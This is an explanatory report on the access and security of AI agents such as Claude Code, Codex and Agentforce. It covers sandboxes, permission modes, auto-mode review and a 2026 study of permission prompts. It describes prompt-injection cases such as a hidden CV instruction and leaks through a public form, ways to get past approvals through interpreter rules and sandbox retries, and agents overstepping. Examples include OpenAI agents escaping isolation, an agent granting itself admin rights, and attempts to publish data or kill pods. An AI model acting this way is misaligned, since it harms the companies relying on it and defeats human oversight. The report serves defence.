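# AI agents in company systems: Claude Code, Salesforce Agentforce and similar tools, their access and their security

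## How an AI agent reaches files, commands and business records

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model calls tools and receives the results until a task is done. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or looking up a customer.

Companies mostly use two kinds of AI agents. Coding agents, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, work on a programmer's files and run commands on a computer. Business agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, work inside customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds accounts, contacts, sales leads and support cases. In both kinds, a model picks the next action based on whatever text it has received, and other software carries out that action using somebody's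 access rights.

### The agent loop

A tool call is a request by the model to do something, such as read a file, run a command or query a record. The model writes the request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and inputs, and then stops. The harness carries out the request and runs the model again with the result. In Codex, for example, the harness appends the output of each tool call to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes a message for the user instead of another call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

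Anthropic's guide for developers who build the Claude Code loop into their own programs includes a worked example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the source file `auth.ts`.

1. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model asks to run the project's tests. The harness runs them in the shell, the text interface through which a user or program runs commands on a computer, and returns the output: three failures.
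3. The model asks to read `auth.ts` and the file that holds its tests. The harness returns both texts.
4. The model asks to edit `auth.ts` and run the tests again. All three now pass.
5. The model reports the fix in words, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

When the request names no file, the agent also has to search for it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent reading the error output and finding the relevant source files before opening and editing them. Either way, the user types one sentence and the model chooses the steps. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and the loop runs until the model stops calling tools unless a developer caps the number of turns or the spending.

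The model never accesses a file directly, so the harness can refuse its calls. In Claude Code, the harness enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions to the model affect what it tries to do, but not what the software allows. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the rejection as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent may therefore look for a way around a restriction to finish its task, even when no attacker is involved.

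### Why shell access is broader than a list of tools

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Most tools do one thing, such as fetch a weather forecast, but the shell tool in Codex takes a command as its main input, so an agent can use this one tool to run any program on the computer. Anthropic likewise tells Claude Code users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

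Such a command has the same access as the person whose account runs it. If the developer can open a file of credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a system), so can the command. It can also reach the internet or the company's database if the computer can. Commands can start other programs too. For example, running a test suite executes whatever code the tests contain, and the person who approved "run the tests" may never have read that code.

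Restricting one tool protects less than it appears to, because the agent can often reach the same data or network another way. Anthropic warns that limiting the agent's web-reading tool to approved sites does not stop it from reaching other sites while the shell is available, since ordinary command-line programs can fetch any address. A rule that blocks a particular command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program when the model invokes it in another form. IT guidance from the University of Vermont notes that the built-in file tools and the shell are separate paths to the same data, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

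A sandbox is a lower-level boundary, enforced by the operating system or a container, that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded. A lecture at UT Austin distinguishes the sandbox, which controls what a process can touch, from permissions, which control when the agent asks for approval. A sandbox needs both file and network limits. Anthropic notes that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

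A sandbox also protects only against what runs inside it. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides but not to tools added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data, such as a ticket system or a customer database. These tools appear in the same list as the shell, but a separate program, called an MCP server, runs them and has to enforce its own limits. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server.

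Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, a program or user should have only the permissions its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, explains why this principle is hard to apply to agents. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task can change halfway through. Fixing a test, for example, may take two files and one command, or it may turn out to need a new package from the internet. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of turning a loose request into an exact set of permissions and checking that those permissions match what the user meant.

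### Four deployments and whose rights they use

An agent's access depends more on where its loop runs than on the model. The table lists typical capabilities, which any company can widen or narrow. An MCP connection can add a capability to any column.

| | Developer's machine | Hosted container | Build pipeline | Business platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose rights** | The developer's own | Those of a temporary machine, plus a limited credential | Those of the automated job | Those of an account that administrators assign |
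| **Read** | Project files, and through the shell whatever the developer can open | A copy of the code | The code and the material that started the job | Records and documents open to the account |
| **Write** | Project files, and more with permission | Files in the container, and code changes the credential allows | Files in the job's workspace, and code changes the job's token allows | Records, through predefined actions |
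| **Execute** | Any command the developer could run | Commands inside the container | Commands inside the job | Predefined actions, usually no shell |
| **Browse** | Yes | Often only approved sites | Depends on the job's network | Only where configured |
| **Query records** | If the machine holds a database credential | If the company connects a database | If the job holds the credential | Yes, this is the main use |
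| **Send messages** | Through the network or connected services | Through permitted connections | Comments on code, if the token allows | Replies, emails and links shown to users |

An agent has the broadest access when it runs on a developer's machine with the developer's rights, since programmers' accounts tend to accumulate keys to other systems. An agent in a hosted container starts with much less access. Anthropic says that in its hosted version of Claude Code, each session gets its own virtual machine with limited network access. The machine holds a restricted credential, which a proxy outside the machine exchanges for the user's real token for GitHub, the service that stores the code. The agent can push changes only to the branch it is working on. A company that runs the sessions on its own infrastructure is responsible for isolation, network limits and credentials.

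A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and release code when something changes in a repository. Usually nobody watches a job as it runs, so nobody can answer a permission prompt, which asks a user to approve a particular action. Anthropic advises developers to use the mode that skips these prompts only in pipelines, containers and other isolated settings. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code also skips its check on whether the user trusts an unfamiliar codebase. The agent is therefore restricted by the job's own limits, above all the credentials its owners give it, instead of by a person's approval.

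Agents on business platforms can take fewer kinds of action than coding agents, but they have access to more sensitive data from the start. An Agentforce agent acts with the permissions of an identity that Salesforce calls the running user, and it can do harm without shell access. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports on agents that could query company accounts and contacts while processing entries that strangers had typed into a public web form.

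### Mistakes, injected instructions and compromised software

An agent can cause damage without an attacker. It may misread the request, mistake production (the live systems and data that customers depend on) for a test copy, or do more than anyone asked. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can easily undo those edits, but Anthropic says this does not extend to databases, deployments and other remote systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a much more serious case of overreach, in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

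In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The candidate doesn't need access to the system and only has to know that it will read the CV. Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which users trick a model into producing something its vendor forbids. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as a risk of embarrassing output, when their own data is at stake.

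Attackers can also compromise the software around the agent. Kim and colleagues list malicious software packages separately from injected instructions, which makes sense because a malicious package can do damage once it runs, even if nothing has fooled the model. They also describe poisoned tools, where the attacker hides instructions in a tool's name or description, or harmful code in the tool itself. Such hidden instructions are prompt injection delivered through software, so the categories overlap.

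These risks are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Vetting packages doesn't prevent a misjudged deletion, and a model that understood its user perfectly could still install a bad package. Limiting what the agent can do helps in both cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and using controls outside it to block prohibited actions, whether they result from manipulation, error or aims that differ from the user's.

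### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the database executes part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data, so the database never treats the data as an instruction. David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A model takes in one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next token. That sequence can hold the user's request, the company's rules and a stranger's web page, and nothing in the way the model processes them marks some as commands and the rest as content.

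Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, Bolin explains, each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with system messages at the top, then the developer's and then the user's. But the model processes a label as just another part of the input from which it predicts its output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking from how a text sounds rather than from its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that delimiters, role labels and warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

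A developer also cannot tell the agent to ignore every instruction it finds, because the agent needs some of them to do its work. A coding agent is supposed to follow the project's notes on how to run the tests, and MCP tools come with descriptions of how to use them. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers write theirs to look as if they do.

Better models may not solve prompt injection. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model. Both claims are unproven and rest on a record of defences that failed once attackers adapted to them. Several techniques make attacks harder, and researchers are working on models that track where each piece of text came from. But a company that deploys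 an agent now has to plan for some injections to succeed.

David C advises thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can cause to use them. He recommends safeguards outside the model, and likes a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule is sound, but applied strictly it would stop a sales agent from comparing a stranger's enquiry with the company's existing accounts, which is a good part of the reason to have the agent.

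### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

Willison offers a test that is easier to apply. He calls an agent's combination of three abilities the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to text that outsiders control
- a way to send information out

An agent with all three abilities can leak data, because an outsider can write text that gets the agent to retrieve private data and send it out. The combination is common because each ability is ordinary and useful by itself. A coding agent on a laptop often has all three from the first day, since it can access credentials on the disk, read web pages and other people's code, and use the shell's network connection. The Agentforce agents in Poireault's report also had all three, as they could access customer records, take in text from a public form, and display links or images. Users of MCP can easily assemble the combination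 by accident, because they mix tools from different sources, and one connection can be enough. Willison points to GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues that anyone can file, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review).

This kind of leak requires private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, so removing any one of the three blocks it. Willison observes that vendors usually remove the way out, presumably because customers want the agent to work with private data and outside material. Closing every way out is hard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. It ran a command for testing connections without asking, on the mistaken assumption that the command could not send data out. Limiting the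 agent's network access is more robust than listing suspect commands, provided that the limit covers every route, including the lookups that turn a site's name into an address.

The test covers only leaks. An agent with no internet connection that reads only its owner's files can still delete the wrong folder. An injected instruction may still be able to make an agent change or erase records, even if the agent has no way to send data out. To protect against such damage, a company has to limit what the agent can alter and keep copies of the data where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

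## Claude Code: file access, shell commands and permission settings

Programmers run Claude Code in a terminal, in a code editor such as VS Code or in a desktop app. On a programmer's machine, Claude Code's permission settings and an optional sandbox limit what it can do with the programmer's access.

Claude Code used to ask the user before every file edit and shell command. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions before they run (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By the end of September, auto mode was the default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

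### What Claude Code can read, edit and run

Claude Code has built-in tools to search, read and edit files, run shell commands, search the web and fetch pages. It can also call any tool the user connects through MCP, and can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own instructions.

A session starts in a working directory, normally the project's folder, and the user can add others. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, which asks the user about most actions, Claude Code can write only to the starting folder and its subfolders unless the user gives permission. It also asks before its file tools read anything elsewhere. Claude Code generally runs a built-in set of shell commands that it treats as read-only without asking, including those that list a folder, print a file or search text. These commands can read more of the disk than the file tools can, unless someone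 restricts them through the sandbox.

Anthropic keeps a list of protected paths, including Git's internal folder, editor settings, shell start-up files, package-manager settings and Claude Code's own configuration. Other programs read or run many of these files automatically, so a small edit can change what happens the next time somebody opens a terminal or commits code. An allow rule in a settings file does not pre-approve writes to these paths.

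Claude Code checks for commands that would delete a critical location, such as the user's home directory, the root directory or the working directory. No allow rule can approve a deletion that this check detects. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and is no substitute for a sandbox.

### The six permission modes

A permission mode decides which actions run without a permission prompt. The table uses the names that users see on screen.

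| Mode | What runs without asking | What still asks or does not run | Isolation and review that Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | Reads in the working directories, and read-only commands | Most edits, other commands and network requests | A virtual machine for scripts and tool calls, especially with outside web services |
| **Accept edits** | The same, plus edits and basic file commands (create, move, copy, delete) in the working directories | Other commands, and changes outside those directories | As for Manual |
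| **Plan** | Reads and read-only commands. Where auto mode is available, a second model reviews other commands | Edits wait until the user approves the plan. Without auto mode, other commands ask | As for Manual |
| **Auto** | Reads, edits in the working directories, and other actions that the second model approves | Actions that match an ask rule, the first file-tool read outside the working directories, and tools that require a person's answer | An isolated environment, according to the March 2026 launch post. The current documentation adds that auto mode does not replace review of sensitive operations |
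| **Don't ask** | Whatever Manual runs without asking, plus actions that the user or organisation has approved in advance | Nothing asks. Claude Code refuses any call that would need a prompt | A build pipeline or another restricted environment |
| **Bypass permissions** | Nearly everything, including writes to protected paths | Actions that match an ask rule, deletions of critical locations, and a few others | A container or virtual machine without internet access |

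Accept edits mode suits people who prefer to review changes afterwards, but it lets the agent delete project files without asking. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code's undo command does not reverse changes made by shell commands, so the user needs another copy to recover anything the agent deletes that way.

Plan mode is for exploring files before editing them. When the user approves the plan, the session leaves plan mode, and one option on the approval prompt switches it to auto mode. If a terminal session was started with bypass mode available, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing, but any edit the model attempts will run.

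Bypass mode skips almost all permission prompts and safety checks. The user has to enable it when starting the session and, the first time, accept responsibility for what happens. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox. Anthropic says that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions", so the advice about containers matters much more here than in the other rows.

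### Allow, ask and deny rules

Users and administrators can add rules for particular tools, commands, files or websites. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run without an approval prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. The permission mode determines what happens to calls that no rule matches.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a company denies every command that starts with `aws`, the program for controlling Amazon's cloud services, the command that lists stored files stays blocked even if a developer allows it. To permit that command, the company would have to replace its broad deny rule with narrower ones.

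Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts before it applies the rules. The chain runs without a prompt only if every part is approved, and any forbidden part blocks it. For symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either matches.

Users create many allow rules by answering a prompt. When a user picks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code usually saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, so an approval given during one task can still apply months later. Approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic advises users to audit their rules regularly.

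A repository can also include its own permission rules, which everyone who downloads it receives. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the folder. It applies deny and ask rules immediately, since these can only restrict the agent. A project's settings file cannot make a session start in auto or bypass mode.

Even a carefully written rule against reading a file has a gap: it covers the built-in file tools and common commands that name the file, but not a script that opens the file.

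Organisations that need finer control can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call. A hook can inspect the full command and block it, force a prompt or let it proceed, although deny and ask rules still apply. By default, a hook that crashes or times out lets the action through, but since October 2026 administrators have been able to specify that such a failure blocks it.

In October 2026, Anthropic added extensions called mods. A mod that the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse, if the machine has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login. If it has either, the deny rule takes precedence by default.

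### Example: allowing a script interpreter

Python scripts run through an interpreter, a program that reads code and carries it out. A programmer who uses Python every day has an obvious reason to let Claude Code run the interpreter without asking permission.

1. Claude Code writes a script that tidies a data file and asks to run it. The programmer reads the command and approves it.
2. The same prompt appears many more times over the afternoon, each time for a harmless script.
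3. The programmer adds the allow rule `Bash(python *)`, where Bash is the name of the shell tool and the asterisk stands for any text. They mean that their analysis scripts may run.
4. The rule actually allows any program written in Python. Python code can read and delete files, contact websites and start other programs, and the agent can write that code itself.

An action that would have caused a permission prompt as a shell command can now run without one as a few lines of Python. A rule that denies the shell's delete command would not stop a Python program from deleting the same files. This can happen without an attacker or an agent looking for a loophole, because short scripts are a normal way to do many jobs.

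Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes rules that allow interpreters as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. It reports that 43% of active command-line users had such a rule in June 2026. Presumably, few of them thought of it as turning off approval for the shell.

The same problem affects other programs that run commands passed to them. A rule that allows anything after the name of a container or development-environment tool lets the agent run any command through that tool. Anthropic recommends rules that include both the tool and the exact inner command, such as one that allows only the project's tests. These rules are much safer, but if the agent can edit the file that the approved command runs, it can still change what that command does.

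When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broad allow rules that cover the whole shell, interpreters and package managers' run commands, so that a second model reviews those commands. Narrow rules stay in effect. The settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

### What auto mode reviews and blocks

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the remaining rules, then approves read-only actions and edits in the working directories, except writes to protected paths. The first time a file tool tries to read outside those directories in an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the user, who can allow or block such reads from then on. The second model reviews nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, but also the tasks the agent gives to subagents and the messages it sends to other agents.

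Anthropic designed the review to block actions that go beyond the user's request, affect unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to come from hostile text that the agent has read. By default, it blocks actions such as these:

- sending sensitive data to outside addresses
- downloading code and immediately running it
- releasing software to production or changing the structure of a production database
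- deleting cloud storage in bulk, or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session
- granting access rights to cloud accounts or repositories
- merging a pull request that no person has approved, or disabling the automated checks on it
- starting another agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox

In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. An approval prompt would have shown a legitimate cloud role, and a hurried user could easily have accepted it.

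The default permissions are fairly generous. The agent can install packages that the project already lists, make read-only web requests, and read the project's credentials file to send each credential to the service it belongs to. It can also push code to any ordinary branch of its working repository, including the main one. In companies where a push to the main branch starts a release, the agent could therefore start one without human approval. An ask rule for pushes or a restriction on the repository itself would return that decision to a person.

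Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewing model blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. However, Claude Code does not save the instruction as a rule, and the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

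Approvals given in conversation must be more exact. The user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite, and the approval normally covers only that action. Some blocks can't be lifted in conversation. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to certain categories of outside service, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

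When the review blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. These thresholds are fixed. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with its other work. Claude Code also denies an action if the review produces no verdict.

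Anthropic argues, based on its own tests, that auto mode is safer than the way people typically answer permission prompts, but it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production. This is sensible, because a reviewing model can detect that a command deletes a database but may have no information about whether the company still needs it.

### Claude Code's sandbox and hosted sessions

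Permission settings and auto mode both try to judge an action before it happens. The sandbox limits the result if that judgement is wrong. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company introduced a sandbox for shell commands that uses security features of Linux and macOS to impose two limits:

- **Files:** a command can read and write in the working directory but cannot change files outside it.
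- **Network:** a command can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy permits approved sites and asks the user about new ones.

Programs that a command starts, called child processes, inherit both limits. In the interpreter example, a Python program inside the sandbox therefore cannot alter files elsewhere on the disk or contact an unapproved site, whatever its code contains. It can still damage the project, and Anthropic notes that a sandboxed command can delete the working directory.

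By default, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Anthropic says that an allow rule or bypass mode can approve the retry without a prompt. A broad allow rule for an interpreter may undo much of the sandbox's protection. A strict setting prevents these retries, and companies that rely on the sandbox as a security boundary should turn it on.

The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the built-in file tools and MCP tools depend on permission rules, so companies need both. They can also combine the sandbox with auto mode. The agent then lists the sites a command needs, and a second model reviews the list and the command. If it approves, only that command can reach those sites.

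The sandbox also reduces interruptions, because Claude Code normally runs sandboxed commands without a prompt. This is true even if the user has a general rule to ask before shell commands, though Claude Code still applies ask rules for particular commands. In 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The announcement gives no sample size or time period, and Anthropic's engineers may not work like other companies' programmers. The figure doesn't measure harm, but it suggests that most of the commands Claude Code used to ask about could run inside fairly tight limits.

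In Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic hosts, each session has only a narrow credential, and the user's real GitHub token stays outside the session. A proxy checks the contents of each request, including which branch it would change, before attaching the real token. Malicious code inside the session could misuse the narrow credential within those limits, but it could not steal the real token, which gives access to the user's other repositories.

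### What administrators can enforce

Managed settings are rules that an organisation's administrators impose and users cannot override. Anthropic notes exceptions for a few security-sensitive settings, but even command-line options cannot override a managed permission rule. Users and projects can still add restrictions, since a deny rule at any level blocks the action.

Administrators can disable two of the six modes, bypass permissions and auto. When they disable auto mode, a session that would have started in it starts in Manual instead, and a running session leaves auto mode when it receives the new setting. Individuals can disable the same modes in their own settings files, for example to stop themselves from using bypass mode.

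Another managed setting makes Claude Code apply only the administrators' permission rules. This is the most direct way to address the interpreter problem in Manual mode, because it cancels the broad allow rules that employees have collected. However, somebody then has to maintain a list of approved commands for the whole company. Administrators can also require a sandbox, and since late September 2026 a project's settings have not been able to widen it or turn it off.

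Companies also use managed settings to loosen the defaults. Garner Health, a customer Anthropic cites, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees and stopped maintaining lists of allowed commands by hand.

The agent often works on the machine that stores a copy of these settings, so it could in principle edit its own restrictions. Anthropic includes that copy among the protected paths. At the end of October 2026, it also changed Claude Code for Team and Enterprise users to reject a stored copy of server-delivered settings if the copy fails verification.

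### How the default changed in 2026

In October 2025, Claude Code was read-only by default and asked before making changes or running most commands. Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional research preview on the Team plan. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and became generally available on 10 July.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. One reason it gave was that users approved 97% of permission prompts. People who had already chosen a default kept it. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

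That exception lasted about six weeks. On 28 September, according to its release notes, Anthropic extended the auto mode default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. It extended the default to some unattended runs the next day, but reversed that change on 16 October. Unattended runs have no one to answer when auto mode goes back to asking for permission.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations. The announcement appears to concern the wider set of Claude apps, since the release notes show that Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions had already switched. It does not imply that Claude Code still started in Manual mode for Enterprise customers.

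The documentation from late November gives these defaults going into December 2026, for sessions where neither the user nor the organisation has chosen a mode:

| Session | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Terminal or VS Code, on any plan, including Enterprise and the API | Auto |
| The same, in an organisation with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Manual |
| The same, on Enterprise or the API with a Claude Code version from before the late-September change | Manual |
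| The same, with a model that does not support auto mode | Manual |
| Unattended runs, and programs built with Anthropic's developer kit | Manual, with refusal of any call that needs approval and has none |

An Enterprise administrator who did nothing during the autumn therefore probably has developers working in auto mode. An organisation that wants people to approve each command has to configure that itself.

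Anthropic also tightened bypass mode in two ways in the autumn and loosened it in one. From 22 October, a session in the desktop app or VS Code blocks a dangerous deletion immediately instead of waiting for an answer. From 30 October, a new setting stops the file tools from writing outside the working directories in every mode, including bypass. On 9 November, Anthropic changed bypass and auto modes so that mods the agent writes turn on without a prompt.

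Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that a version of Claude Code released on 16 November asks for approval for a few more tool calls in bypass mode, and denies them when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's documentation from later that month is consistent with this, since it describes a set of actions that no mode approves automatically. This report relies on Morph's guide for the date and extent of the change. Anthropic has also added an option to turn off the deletion prompt in bypass mode, and says to use it only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

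## Do people check what they approve? Anthropic's 2026 study of permission prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default after concluding that most people do not read permission prompts closely enough for the prompts to protect them. Its August 2026 announcement gave four kinds of evidence: usage records, an experiment with paid testers, a comparison of real sessions, and a prompt-injection test by an outside firm. Anthropic produced or paid for all of this evidence and had a product decision to defend. Independent studies from the same year support part of its case, mainly the claims about how people handle prompts.

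### How often users approve, reject and bypass

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, Anthropic reported in August. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. It attributed the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

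An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless, because most prompts concern routine commands and someone who studied each one would also approve nearly all of them. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex examines every request it receives and approves around 99%, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably safe, but thinks that a rate this high suggests people are approving them by reflex.

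The figure for plans shows that users do reject some requests. But a plan proposes how to do a job, and people can reject it over its design or scope without seeing any danger in it. A permission prompt concerns one step of a job the user has already ordered, so even attentive users would probably reject prompts less often than plans.

Better evidence of fatigue comes from users who have chosen to skip the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for the shell, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and 43% had interpreter rules. Together they make up nearly all of the users with allow rules,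 so hardly any had written only narrow ones.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour among OpenAI's own staff, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed any command beginning with the word "python". They also describe people switching to the unrestricted mode because the prompts frustrated them. Both companies therefore have reason to think that frequent prompts lead some users to give the agent more freedom than they would with fewer prompts.

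### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

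Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and the tester, 943 commands would have been stopped, only six more than with auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and about 5% of those it allowed. A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, and these testers rarely did. On these figures, adding a person who approves prompts out of habit to auto mode provides almost no extra protection. Auto mode still missed 116 dangerous commands,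 or 11%, as Willison points out in his comments on the results.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

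Fatigue cannot explain why about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have formed the habit of approving prompts before the study, or they may not have understood what the command did. They also had little to lose, since the code was not theirs and the environment existed only for the study. A developer with a live database on the same machine might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so it is unclear whether the study overstates or understates how often developers approve dangerous commands.

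The 89% may also not carry over to dangerous actions that grow out of the agent's task, as they often do in real work. The study swapped clearly dangerous commands into a session where the agent was doing something else, and an unrelated command is easier to recognise, for a model as well as for a person, than an action that looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic describes two cases of the harder kind among its own staff, both of which auto mode stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, during a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers that run software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs.

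The experiment also didn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Without that rate, the 89% is hard to judge, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands and be useless. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is having a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks. But the 10% figure doesn't show whether the blocks were correct.

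The experiment suggests that auto mode did far better than people answering prompts by habit. It did not test careful reviewers who know the system, read the command and have time to ask what it will do. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with developers working on their own projects, which would be the most useful next study.

### Harm in flagged sessions

In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined real work in sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all of them came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

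- **Severity of harm:** 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A score of 7 meant harm to production, such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.
- **Explicitness of the request:** this scale separated harm that the user had directly asked for from harm that the agent caused with less direction.

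Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the paid testers, these users had their own projects at stake. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so neither gives the chance that an ordinary session goes wrong. The comparison between modes also depends on what gets a session flagged. In an invented example, people run equal numbers of sessions in the two modes, and ten sessions in each do serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including the harmful ones, the rates would be about 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm. The real bias could favor either mode. Ruling it out would require knowing how many sessions each mode had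 in total and how many the systems flagged.

Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people who worked on sensitive production systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves. If so, their sessions would have had more chances for serious harm regardless of how well the prompts worked.

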